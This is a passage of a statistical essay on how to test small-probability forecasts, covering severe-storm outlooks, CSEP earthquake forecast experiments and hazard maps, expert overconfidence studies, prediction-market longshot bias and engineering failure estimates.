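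Herman and colleagues repeated the test on a much finer grid, with probabilities that rose smoothly from one line to the next. The tornado forecasts now appeared slightly too high at the low end and slightly too low at the high end. Hail and wind forecasts, which had looked well calibrated, appeared too high across most of the range. The finer version also had better Brier scores, so it probably captures more of the information in the maps. But the calibration results depend on how the maps are converted into probabilities on a grid, which the forecasters never specified. Anyone testing small probabilities should settle such choices with the forecasters in advance.

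The team measured overall skill as the percentage improvement in the Brier score over a forecast based on the long-run frequency for each place and date. On the coarse grid, the improvement was 4.9 percent for tornadoes, 7.6 percent for hail and 9.3 percent for wind. The comparison put the outlooks at a disadvantage because the long-run forecast could use the usual tornado frequencies, which are far below 2 percent, while the outlooks' probability was treated as zero everywhere outside the 2 percent line.

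The outlooks do not state tornado probabilities below 2 percent, so a chance of 1.5 percent and a chance of one in a million both appear as a blank area on the map. The calibration of these smaller probabilities therefore cannot be checked, even though the record covers millions of place-days with a small chance of a tornado.

### Neighbouring places share storms

The number of forecasts greatly overstates the amount of evidence, because one weather system can produce tornadoes in many places. Herman and colleagues treated two forecasts as dependent if they were on the same day and their 40-kilometre circles overlapped. They treated all other pairs as independent, reasoning that severe storms are usually small and that reports of them are scattered.

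This allowance seems too small. On the coarse grid, neighbouring points are 80 kilometres apart, so their circles touch without overlapping and the rule treats every point as independent. But if a forecaster misjudges how far north warm, moist air will reach, the probabilities will be wrong over a large area. If a 2 percent area covers 50 grid points and the outcomes at any two points have a correlation of only 0.05, the effective sample size is 50/3.45, or about 14.

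A tester could deal with this by resampling whole days instead of single points. The tester would create many artificial records, each made of 2,922 days drawn at random from the real record, with repeats allowed and all the places on each day kept together. The spread of results across these records would then reflect storms that hit several places at once. That spread could still be too narrow if a weather pattern lasts several days, in which case the tester could resample whole weeks.

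Dean and colleagues at the Storm Prediction Center measure reliability by the share of the forecast area that had a tornado nearby. They plot the average and the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The range is useful because an average close to the stated probability may combine many outlooks with no tornadoes and a few large outbreaks.

The storm reports are another source of error. Herman and colleagues treated a place without a report as a place without a tornado, so any unreported tornado made the forecasts look too high. Finley had the same problem even with more than 800 reporting stations, which he considered too few for the area. Missing reports can't explain why the observed frequency was above 10 percent where the outlook gave 5, because correcting for them would make that gap larger.

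The result also changes if a tester treats the lines as yes/no warnings. Hitchens and Brooks had to do this to apply the SEDI to the outlooks in *Evaluation of SPC Outlooks using the Symmetric Extremal Dependency Index* (2014). Their later paper, *Determining Criteria for Missed Events to Evaluate Significant Severe Convective Outlooks* (2017), covered especially severe storms from 2005 to 2015 and found too many forecasts of almost every kind. Herman and colleagues think the yes/no treatment explains why their own results differ. If a calibrated forecaster gives 100 places a 10 percent chance, about 90 will have no event. Counting all 100 as "yes" forecasts turns those 90 into false alarms, although the forecaster made no mistake.

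### Machine-learning models and record-breaking weather

*FuXi-Extreme* (2023), which presents a machine-learning model for forecasting extreme rain and wind, uses the SEDI because the critical success index tends to zero for extreme events. It also calculates the critical success index for fixed rainfall amounts and wind speeds, which are more relevant to damage than percentiles of the local climate. High percentiles are better for comparing regions, since an amount of rain that is extreme in a desert may be ordinary on a wet coast.

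A good SEDI at a high percentile is weak evidence that a model can forecast record-breaking weather well. A machine-learning model can learn from past cases above the 99th percentile, because they make up 1 percent of the data. It has no past example of a value above the record at the same place, so it has to extrapolate or draw on what happened elsewhere. If the model underestimates the largest values, it may still rank dangerous days above safe ones and score well on discrimination, but any probabilities based on its forecasts would be too low. The threshold-weighted CRPS could detect this if the model gives full distributions, but only if the test period includes enough values beyond the old records.

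Records are common enough to study when a tester combines data from many places. In an unchanging climate, each of 41 years is equally likely to have the highest value, so the chance that the 41st year sets a record is 1/41, or about 2.4 percent. In a network of 1,000 stations, about 24 would set new annual records that year, though many of these records could come from the same storm or heatwave. Warming makes heat records more common than this and cold records less common.

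A fair test would ask the model for the probability of a new record at every station on every day, including days when no record was broken. Measuring errors only on the days when a record was broken would recreate the forecaster's dilemma.

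## Testing earthquake forecasts and seismic hazard maps

Seismologists forecast the probability of large earthquakes because nobody can predict when and where the next one will strike. For any one place and short period, this probability is nearly always small, so the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group of researchers, tests forecasts by pooling thousands of places. Testing hazard maps, which guide building standards, poses the same problem over much longer periods.

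### Forecasts that nobody can change afterwards

CSEP's main rule is that modellers must submit their forecasts before the earthquakes happen. If a model updates its forecast every day, the modellers submit its code and CSEP runs it. The organisers also fix the region, the tests and the source of earthquake data in advance.

Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, contrast prospective testing with "pseudo-prospective" testing, in which modellers build a forecast from old data and test it on later earthquakes that have already happened. The modellers don't use the later data directly, but they may know what happened, and this can influence how they build the model.

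The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) experiment was the first competitive test of this kind, according to *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts* (Lee, Turcotte and colleagues, 2011). It covered earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in and just around California from 2006 to 2010. The organisers expected at least 20 earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more in five years, but only about two of magnitude 6 or more, which would have been too few for the test (Sachs, Lee and colleagues, 2012, *Evaluating the RELM Test Results*).

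The organisers divided the region into 7,682 cells, each about 10 kilometres across, and magnitudes into 41 bins. A forecast for the whole region therefore consisted of 314,962 expected earthquake counts, one for each combination of cell and magnitude bin.

### The number, spatial and likelihood tests

CSEP's original tests convert these expected numbers into probabilities with the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a known average rate. If a forecast expects λ earthquakes, the chance of exactly k is

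P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

The chance of at least one earthquake is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of earthquakes. When λ is small, this chance is almost equal to λ. For example, an expected number of 0.01 gives a chance of 0.995 percent.

The number test adds up the expected earthquakes over all cells and magnitudes and checks whether the observed total falls within the middle 95 percent of the Poisson distribution with that mean. For a forecast of 20 earthquakes, this range is 12 to 29, so the test would reject the forecast if 31 occurred.

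The spatial test checks whether the earthquakes occurred in the right places, regardless of how many there were. The tester rescales the forecast to match the observed total, then adds up the logarithms of its probabilities for the number of earthquakes observed in each cell. A computer generates thousands of artificial catalogues from the same forecast and scores them the same way. If the real catalogue scores lower than about 95 percent of the artificial ones, too many of the earthquakes occurred in places where the forecast probability was low. A similar test compares magnitudes, and the likelihood test scores number, place and magnitude together.

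A forecast can pass the spatial test by being vague. If it spreads the expected earthquakes evenly over the region, every catalogue with the same number of active cells gets the same score, so the test can't distinguish the real pattern from the artificial ones. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) notes that a model that passes CSEP's tests may be worse than one that fails them. Evaluators therefore need to combine the tests with direct comparisons between models.

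### Thirty-one earthquakes in California

The RELM region had 31 earthquakes of the required size in five years. Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*, compared 17 forecasts and found that Helmstetter and colleagues' forecast was the best, whether or not aftershocks were counted. It was a smoothed map of earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more since 1981, based on the assumption that larger earthquakes will occur where small ones have been common.

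The 31 earthquakes fell in 22 cells. Someone with no information about location would have given each cell a chance of 22/7,682, or 0.29 percent. Sachs and colleagues rescaled five of the forecasts to the same total and found the probability each gave to the 22 active cells. The Helmstetter forecast gave them an average of only 2.8 percent, but that is about ten times the uninformed figure and shows substantial skill.

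Another forecast, by Wiemer and Schorlemmer, shows the danger of setting a probability too low. It gave a rescaled chance of about 1 in 6 million to a cell off the northern coast where a magnitude 5.0 earthquake occurred in June 2007. A different forecast gave the same cell 0.7 percent. In logarithmic score, the Wiemer and Schorlemmer forecast gained about 31.7 over the uninformed forecast on the other 21 active cells, but lost 9.8, almost a third of that gain, on this one.

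Five years is also a short period for judging the total rate. With about 30 expected earthquakes, the 95 percent range for the observed count extends roughly 36 percent either side of the forecast, even if the earthquakes are independent. Strader and colleagues found that several RELM forecasts that passed the number test for 2006 to 2010 overestimated the number of earthquakes for 2011 to 2015. Two US Geological Survey models passed in both periods but tended to underestimate the number over 40 years.

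Later results also support the rule against testing on past earthquakes. Researchers combined RELM forecasts into hybrids, some of which did significantly better than the Helmstetter forecast on old data. *Prospective Evaluation of Multiplicative Hybrid Earthquake Forecast Models for California* then tested 16 hybrids on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more from 2011 to 2020. None was significantly more informative than the Helmstetter forecast.

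### Why clusters make the number test too strict

Earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, so their numbers vary more between periods than a Poisson distribution predicts. Seventeen of the 31 RELM earthquakes occurred in one area near the Mexican border: a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2010, eight of its aftershocks and an earlier swarm of eight. If the magnitude 7.2 earthquake had come a year later, the five-year total would have been much lower, even though the long-run rate was the same.

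A common replacement is the negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter to allow for the extra variation. In one version, with parameters τ and ν,

mean = τ(1 − ν)/ν

variance = mean/ν

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. If ν is one third, the variance is three times the mean.

Suppose a forecast of 20 earthquakes is correct on average, but the actual number has a variance of 60 because earthquakes cluster. The Poisson test would reject this correct forecast 24 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent if the earthquakes were independent. A total of 31 or more would be strong evidence against the forecast in the Poisson test, because it has a 1.3 percent chance under the Poisson distribution, but it has an almost 10 percent chance under the negative binomial distribution with the larger variance.

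Even the negative binomial distribution may be too narrow. *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing* (2016) found that earthquake numbers in two global catalogues had heavier tails than this distribution. Testers don't have to choose a distribution when a model generates whole artificial catalogues, because they can count the earthquakes in each one and see where the observed number falls among those counts. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) uses this version of the number test.

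### Eleven years of next-day forecasts

The largest CSEP test so far shows how much the assumed distribution matters. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated forecasts that CSEP's computers had issued every midnight for the following day. Between August 2007 and August 2018, the test region had 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. The region was divided into 7,682 cells and the test covered about 4,000 days, so there was roughly one earthquake per 52,000 cell-days, an average daily probability of about 0.002 percent per cell.

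| Test | Models that passed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Total number, Poisson | 2 |
| Total number, negative binomial | 20 |
| Location | 15 |
| Magnitude | 21 |

One model that failed the Poisson test had forecast 678 earthquakes, and 579 occurred. The gap is almost four Poisson standard deviations, but a forecast 17 percent too high would still be useful for most purposes.

The 20 passes out of 21 on the negative binomial test are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear. One model passed even though its forecast was about 44 percent too high. The width of the acceptable range is also uncertain, because the team estimated the variance from past periods as long as each model's test, and a catalogue covering less than a century contains only a few separate periods of about ten years.

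On the days when four major earthquakes or swarms began, every available model forecast too few earthquakes. This result needs similar caution because the team chose those days for their many earthquakes, which is another case of the forecaster's dilemma. The forecasts for the two weeks after each event are more informative. For most of the events, over 80 percent of the models forecast acceptable daily counts in that period.

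Bayona and colleagues also compared the daily models with the Helmstetter forecast, which never changes. Between January 2009 and September 2010, the two best daily models beat it by about 5.85 in logarithmic score per active cell, which means they gave the outcome about 350 times the probability for each such cell. Much of the gain came during earthquake sequences, when one day's earthquakes are a good guide to where the next day's will be. Over about three months in 2012, with only 15 active cells, even the best model's lead was not statistically significant.

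### A gambling score that rewards the wrong forecast

Some CSEP experiments ranked models with a score based on betting. In each cell, every forecaster divides a stake of 1 between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" in proportion to the stated probabilities. Those who bet on the actual outcome share all the stakes in proportion to their bets. If forecaster i states p_i and the average forecast is m, the winnings are

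p_i/m − 1 if an earthquake happens

(1 − p_i)/(1 − m) − 1 if none happens

This was attractive because it needs no outside benchmark and allows forecasters to skip cells. But Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, proved that it is improper when three or more forecasters compete, so an incorrect forecast can have a better expected score than the correct one. If the true chance is q, the expected winnings are

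(p_i − m)(q − m) / [m(1 − m)].

Suppose the true chance is 0.1 percent and three forecasters say 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 percent. The average is 0.203 percent. Over 1,000 such cells, their expected winnings are:

| Forecast | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | +0.98 |
| 0.1% (correct) | +0.53 |
| 0.5% | −1.51 |

The forecaster who gives one-tenth of the true probability can expect to win almost twice as much as the forecaster who gives the true probability. The forecaster whose probability is too high bets too much on "earthquake", so a bet on "no earthquake" pays better than fair odds, and the forecaster with the lowest probability bets the most on "no earthquake". If the average forecast were too low instead, the score would reward forecasters for giving probabilities that are too high.

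The score is proper when there are only two forecasters, but testers can still misuse it by scoring each model separately against the same reference model and then comparing the winnings. If the reference model's probability is too high, a forecast of zero can score better than the true probability. Serafini and colleagues recommend the Brier or logarithmic score, in which a forecaster's result does not depend on who else takes part.

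They also examined how much data a ranking needs. Two forecasters give 0.1 percent and one third of that to each of 10,000 independent cells, and the tester declares a winner only if a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in average score excludes zero. These are the results when 0.1 percent is correct:

| Score | Correct winner | No winner | Wrong winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 21% | 79% | 0.05% |
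| Logarithmic | 30% | 70% | 0.05% |
| Gambling, against a reference of 0.5% | almost 0% | 67% | 33% |

Comparisons using the proper scores rarely favor the wrong forecaster, but they are usually inconclusive. The expected number of active cells is 10 under one forecast and 3.3 under the other, and the comparison using the logarithmic score favors the higher forecast only when 12 or more cells are active.

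This rule is stricter than necessary if one of the two forecasts must be exactly right. A test that rejects the lower forecast at eight or more active cells would detect the error about 78 percent of the time, with a false-positive rate of about 2 percent. But all real forecasts are somewhat wrong, and the tester wants to know which is closer to the truth. The interval then has to exclude the rate at which the two forecasts would have equal expected scores, which for the logarithmic score is about six active cells in 10,000. Choosing the correct forecaster about 80 percent of the time would then take roughly 45,000 independent cells, and clustering would raise that number.

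### L'Aquila: a large increase to a small probability

On 6 April 2009, after months of small tremors, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck the Italian city of L'Aquila and killed about 300 people. In the days before, the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near the site was close to 0.1 percent, so Serafini and colleagues chose that probability for their examples.

Swarms of small earthquakes can raise the chance of a large one many times over. If the chance in an ordinary week is 1 in 100,000, for example, a hundredfold rise still brings it to only 1 in 1,000. If a mayor evacuated the city at every such forecast, about 999 of every 1,000 evacuations would not be followed by a large earthquake. Cheaper measures, such as moving people out of the weakest buildings, could still make sense.

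The earthquake is evidence that the chance had risen, but it would support a forecast of 1 percent even more strongly than one of 0.1 percent. To check the figure itself, a tester would need the forecasts for thousands of similar situations, including all the swarms that died out without a large earthquake.

### The 475-year earthquake

A common type of hazard map shows, for each site, the level of shaking that has a 10 percent chance of being exceeded within 50 years. If such shaking occurs at a constant annual rate r, then

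1 − e^(−50r) = 0.10, so r = −ln(0.9)/50 = 0.0021.

The average interval, called the return period, is 1/r, or 475 years. The chance in any one year is about 0.21 percent. Because the return period is an average, two such events could occur in one decade, and there is a 37 percent chance of none in 475 years.

A lifetime of records from one site is too short to test a hazard map. The chance that shaking never exceeds the mapped level in 50 years is 90 percent if the map is right and 81 percent if the true rate is twice as high, so 50 years without an exceedance barely distinguishes the two. Ruling out a rate higher than the map's at the usual 5 percent level would take about 1,400 years without an exceedance.

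Testers can count exceedances at many sites instead of waiting many years at one. Among 100 independent sites, shaking should exceed the mapped level at about 10 in 50 years, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 16. If the true rates were twice as high, the expected count would be 19, and the observed count would be above 16 a little under three-quarters of the time.

This assumes that the sites don't share earthquakes. Suppose the 100 sites form ten groups of ten, and any earthquake that causes an exceedance at one site causes one at every site in its group. The expected number is still 10, but there is a 35 percent chance of no exceedances and a 26 percent chance of 20 or more. A count of 20 would be strong evidence against the map if the sites were independent, but it would be unsurprising with these groups, and real sites fall somewhere between the two cases.

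### Bad maps or bad luck

Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, argued that recent disasters had exposed serious flaws in the maps. The earthquakes in Wenchuan, China, in 2008, Haiti in 2010 and Tohoku, Japan, in 2011 all struck areas mapped as less hazardous than places nearby. The explanation reported in TIME's *Earthquake Damage* is that mapmakers often lack data on past earthquakes and fall back on their preconceptions. Stein and Friedrich (2014) add the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, where the shaking was much stronger than the level predicted for the next 10,000 years. They complain that nobody had tested the maps' predictions objectively.

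A list of disasters is weak evidence by itself against a hazard map, because it leaves out the places where the map was right. Shaking with a 10,000-year return period has a 0.5 percent chance of occurring at any one site in 50 years, so about five of 1,000 independent sites should experience it in that time. How surprising it is for one city to have such shaking therefore depends on how many cities could have had it.

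Low-hazard areas can also have many earthquakes simply because they are large. EARTH magazine reproduces a map by Geller on which every Japanese earthquake since 1979 with ten or more deaths falls in a zone marked as low hazard. If such zones cover ten times the area of the high-hazard zones and have a fifth of the earthquake rate per unit area, they should have two-thirds of the earthquakes. The chance that ten independent earthquakes would all fall there is then (2/3)^10, or less than 2 percent, so that result would still be evidence against the map. The list becomes useful evidence once the tester calculates how many earthquakes the map implies for each zone.

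Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, replied to earlier versions of the criticism by Geller and by Stein and colleagues. They said the critics had confused observations of where earthquakes occur with calculations of ground shaking. A hazard calculation combines the rate of possible earthquakes with the range of shaking each could cause at a site. A large earthquake in a low-hazard area does not contradict the calculation, which gives such earthquakes a low but nonzero probability. Hanks and colleagues also warned that abandoning the method would have serious consequences, since engineers rely on it to design buildings.

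The maps' defenders are right that single earthquakes cannot refute the maps, but this does not show that the maps are correct. If the defenders can call every surprise bad luck, they need to say what pattern of surprises would change their minds.

In *Testing for ontological errors in probabilistic forecasting models of natural systems*, Marzocchi and Jordan (2014) propose testing a model using an "experimental concept", a rule from outside the model that specifies which observations to group together. For a hazard map, the rule might define the data as yearly exceedances at a chosen set of sites and treat the years as interchangeable. The model then implies a range of frequencies for these data, and observations outside that range are evidence against it.

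The range must include the modellers' uncertainty about the rate. Suppose a map gives a 10 percent chance at each of 100 independent sites, and 18 exceed their level. If 10 percent is an exact claim, the chance of 18 or more is 1 percent. If the modellers consider rates of 5, 10 and 15 percent across all sites equally credible, their average is still 10 percent, but the chance of 18 or more is about 8 percent. The same record is therefore strong evidence against the exact claim but only weak evidence against the uncertain one. Marzocchi and colleagues (2026) argue that modellers must state all their uncertainties so that others can evaluate their forecasts properly. That seems right, provided they do so before seeing the outcomes, since a range widened afterwards could be made to fit any result.

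### Old records and balanced rocks

Historical accounts of earthquake damage can extend a test to several centuries. Over 500 years, about 65 of 100 independent sites should exceed their 475-year level of shaking at least once if the map is right, and about 88 if the true rates are twice as high. These numbers are much easier to tell apart than the 10 and 19 expected over 50 years. But converting descriptions of fallen chimneys and cracked churches into levels of shaking is uncertain, and quiet periods may only reflect missing records.

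Such tests are also retrospective, because mapmakers use the same historical earthquakes to draw the maps. Mapmakers raised the mapped hazard in Italy after the 2002 Molise earthquake and in Japan after the Tohoku earthquake. Testing the new maps on those earthquakes would overstate the maps' accuracy, because the revisions already took them into account.

Modern instruments measure shaking better, but their records cover a shorter time. In the United States, recorded peak accelerations have generally agreed with the national hazard maps. For slower shaking, at a period of one second, the values on the California maps appear to have been too high.

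Precariously balanced rocks can be used to test hazard maps over thousands of years. Geologists estimate how long a rock has been balanced that way and how much shaking would topple it. If a rock has stood for 10,000 years, and the map gives shaking that strong a return period of T years, the rock's chance of surviving is e^(−10,000/T). This is 37 percent if T is 10,000 years and 1.8 percent if T is 2,475. If T is 475, it is less than one in a billion, so either the map greatly overstates the hazard at that site or the geologists have misjudged the rock's age or stability.

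A balanced rock that is still standing can show that a map overstates the hazard, but it is rarely good evidence that a map understates it. The surviving rocks are also a selected sample, because the ones that fell can no longer be measured. If 50 rocks at separate sites each had a 1.8 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one would still be standing is about 60 percent. A fair test therefore needs an estimate of how many balanced rocks there were originally.

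## How often events called nearly impossible happened

Few people have made enough small-probability forecasts for the kind of test that seismologists run. The available records come from quiz answers, political forecasts, market prices and engineering estimates, and their errors differ in direction. Events that experts and engineers called nearly impossible happened much more often than they expected. Cheap contracts on prediction markets usually pay out less often than their prices imply.

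### Answers held at a thousand to one

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied extreme confidence in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). Participants chose the answer to a general-knowledge question that they thought more likely to be right and stated how sure they were. In some experiments, they judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right, which let them express far more confidence than 99 percent.

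When participants gave odds of 1,000 to 1 that an answer was right, they should have been wrong about once in a thousand times. They were wrong roughly 10 to 20 percent of the time, at least a hundred times too often. Even at odds of a million to one, several answers in a hundred were wrong. Participants were also willing to bet money on their stated confidence, so choosing large numbers carelessly is unlikely to fully explain the errors.

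These were questions of fact, not forecasts, and the error rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. Suicide kills more Americans than homicide, but many people believe the opposite, so a question about that pair can produce dozens of confident errors from one misconception. A quiz with many such questions will make people look more overconfident than they are in daily life. The result is good evidence that people can feel almost certain and be wrong, but the error rate of 10 to 20 percent is specific to that set of questions.

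### Political events that forecasters ruled out

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analyses more than 80,000 forecasts, which he collected over almost two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. Outcomes that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 percent of the time.

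With three outcomes, the average base rate is one in three. The outcomes that experts ruled out happened less than half as often as that, so the experts had some ability to tell which outcomes were unlikely. But anyone who treated "impossible" as 1 percent would have underestimated their probability by a factor of about 15. An expert can fairly defend a single miss by saying that the event almost didn't happen, but that defence doesn't work for 15 misses in a hundred.

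Later forecasters did much better on average. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions. It compared the probability forecasters gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome happened. Forecasters were 65.4 percent sure on average and right 63.3 percent of the time, a gap of 2.1 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 3). Tetlock's experts had an average gap of 12 points, and of more than 20 on long-term forecasts in their own field.

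The most confident forecasts were much less reliable than this average suggests:

| Stated probability of the likeliest outcome | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| 65.4% (average of all forecasts) | 63.3% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 100% | 84% |

About 7.8 percent of the forecasts, or 38,600, gave one outcome a probability of 100 percent. They therefore gave every other outcome zero probability, but in 16 percent of cases one of those other outcomes happened. This is close to Tetlock's 15 percent, although average overconfidence differed greatly between the two studies.

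Rounding explains only a little of this. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) found in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the project's forecasters used an average of 22 to 30 different probabilities in a year, compared with the 21 available on a scale with steps of 5 points. A forecaster who rounds to such a scale might enter 100 percent when he means 98, but this could account for an error rate of at most 2.5 percent, not 16.

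IARPA's choice of questions probably explains more. It left out events that it thought had less than a 10 percent or more than a 90 percent chance of happening, so a forecaster who entered zero was claiming certainty about something the organizers considered open. Forecasts of zero would surely have failed less often on a random selection of unlikely events, such as a war between two friendly neighbours. The 16 percent figure therefore applies to forecasts of zero on questions that informed observers considered uncertain.

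Moore and colleagues found that training and teamwork reduced overconfidence from 4.3 points among untrained individuals to 0.7 among trained teams. But accuracy fell off at confidence levels near 100 percent in all four groups they compared. A group can therefore have almost no overconfidence on average and still be badly calibrated at the extremes.

The study left out the project's superforecasters, the top 2 percent of participants each year, so it can't show whether they avoided this error. Mellers and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' probabilities to seven equally wide categories worsened their average Brier score by 10.4 percent, so the exact numbers evidently contained information. However, the comparison covers the whole probability scale, and confusing 1 percent with 0.1 percent would barely change the Brier score.

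### Cheap contracts on prediction markets

Cheap contracts on prediction markets also provide many small probabilities to check. Bettors have long known that bets on unlikely outcomes lose more on average than bets on likely ones, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. If cheap contracts lose money before fees, the events happened less often than the prices implied.

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts from 12,403 events on Kalshi between 2021 and April 2025. They recorded the last price before each market closed and, where available, the price at the same time on each of the previous ten days. Buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost over 60 percent of their money after fees. Fees were only about 7 percent of the price, and only the trader who accepted an existing offer paid them, so these contracts must have won little more than 40 percent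 as often as their prices implied.

*The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, jonbecker's study of 72.1 million trades on Kalshi, found a smaller bias. Contracts at 5 cents won 4.18 percent of the time, and buying Yes at 1 cent had an expected loss of 41 percent. The two analyses weight the data differently. Bürgi and colleagues count every contract equally on each day, including thinly traded ones in their last hours. Many of those contracts sat at 1 cent, the lowest possible price, even if the event had become almost impossible.

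On Polymarket, the result depends even more on the weighting. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined purchases from November 2022 to March 2026, using a dataset of 588 million trades. They calculated the average return in three ways. In this table, the last column is the return plus one, which gives the ratio of observed to expected wins:

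| Purchases | Weighting | Average return | Wins relative to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, under 10 cents (Bürgi and colleagues) | Each contract on each day | Below −60% | About 0.4 |
| Kalshi, 5 cents (jonbecker) | Not stated | −16% | 0.84 |
| Polymarket, under 10 cents (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe) | Each dollar | −19.4% | 0.81 |
| The same | Each market | −6.3% | 0.94 |
| The same | Each event | +4.1% | 1.04 |

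An "event" here is a group of related markets, such as one for each candidate in an election. Suppose an event has 20 candidates at 5 cents each and none of them wins, while ten unrelated single-market events also trade at 5 cents and one of them happens. The 20 candidates all return −100 percent, and the ten single markets return an average of +100 percent. The average return is −33 percent over all 30 markets, and +82 percent over the 11 events if the 20 candidates count as one. Both averages are correct, but the average over events is more useful for learning how often separate surprises happen.

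The dollar-weighted loss of 19.4 percent is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval that includes zero. Returns on cheap contracts vary enormously because most contracts lose everything and a few pay many times their price. At a price of 1 cent, estimating the return to within 10 percentage points takes about 40,000 independent contracts, and contracts on the same election or the same day's Bitcoin price are not independent.

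The bias varies by market. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found it in politics and cryptocurrency, but found that cheap sports contracts made money. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier evidence of a reverse bias in betting on North American baseball and ice hockey.

Even within one kind of question, the error can change as the event approaches. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. From December 2025 to May 2026, contracts under 10 cents were overpriced by about 0.9 cents two days before the warmest time of the day. The overpricing shrank as that time approached, and in the last few hours the contracts were slightly underpriced.

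Qiu and Qiu then tested bets against the cheap contracts in July 2026, using prices from 30 to 48 hours ahead. These bets won 97.8 percent of the time but lost 0.13 percent before fees, because they cost almost 98 cents each. The unlikely temperatures came up in 2.2 percent of cases, almost exactly as often as the prices implied. The 11,924 trades covered at most 310 city-days, so they are weak evidence that the earlier bias had gone.

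### Why a price near zero is not simply a belief

A longshot price can be too high even when every trader knows the true probability. Suppose an event has a 0.1 percent chance of happening within a year and a Yes contract costs 3 cents. A trader who buys No for 97 cents can expect to collect 99.9 cents, a return of 3 percent. If a savings account pays 4 percent and the exchange pays no interest, the trader is better off leaving the money in the bank. Betting against the event is worthwhile only when Yes costs more than about 3.9 cents, or 39 times the true probability.

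This effect depends on how long the money is locked up. If the market closes in ten days, the same calculation gives a price of only 0.21 cents. All the Kalshi prices in Bürgi and colleagues' data came from the last ten days before a market closed, so locked capital can explain very little of that bias. It could explain much more of a low price on a question that stays open for years. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested this explanation on events where traders can use the same collateral for several outcomes. Selling longshots ties up less money there, but buyers' losses were no smaller.

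Fees can also be large relative to very small probabilities. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, a trader who accepted an offer at price P paid a fee of 0.07P(1 − P) per contract. The fee is 0.069 cents on both a 1-cent Yes contract and the matching 99-cent No contract, which is 7 percent of the Yes contract's price and 7 percent of the No contract's largest possible profit. Whelan, in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, shows with a model that equal fees on both sides can leave the price equal to the true probability, while a fee on winnings generally does not. Fees can't be the whole cause of longshot buyers' losses on Polymarket, since these buyers also lost money in markets with no reported fees.

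Traders' attitudes to risk also matter. Someone who pays 2 cents for a 1 percent chance of a dollar may know the odds and enjoy the chance of a large win. The trader on the other side risks 98 cents to gain 2. On Kalshi, people who posted their own offers and bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned an average of 2.6 percent, but their returns had a standard deviation of 33 percent. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that many investors may not find that average return worth the risk.

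Even if traders care only about expected profit, the price can differ from their average belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by the economist Charles Manski in which everyone stakes all their wealth. In that model, a price p is compatible with any average belief between p² and 2p − p². The range is 25 to 75 percent at a price of 50 cents and 0.01 to 1.99 percent at 1 cent, so at 1 cent the average trader could believe that the chance is one in 10,000. Real traders rarely stake everything they have, so the range is extreme, but it shows that a low price can be a poor guide to what traders believe.

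Some traders probably do overestimate small probabilities. Bürgi and colleagues could not reproduce the Kalshi returns with a model in which beliefs were right on average. Their preferred version assumes that, for a true probability π, the average belief is

π + 0.09(0.5 − π).

They call this bias modest, which is true in percentage points, but the formula gives an average belief of 5.4 percent for a true probability of 1 percent, and 4.5 percent for an event that cannot happen. The formula fits returns averaged over 10-cent price bands and was not meant for such small probabilities, so using it to estimate what traders believe about a one-in-a-thousand event would be a mistake.

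If 5-cent contracts win 4 percent of the time, 5 percent is too high as a forecast, whatever the reason for the bias. But the reason matters when the bias is used as evidence about human judgement, because high longshot prices do not establish that people asked directly for a probability would also overestimate it.

### Shuttle losses and reactor meltdowns

Engineers often have to estimate the risk of failure before they have seen any failures. In his appendix to the commission report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from NASA's management. Feynman pointed out that the lower figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

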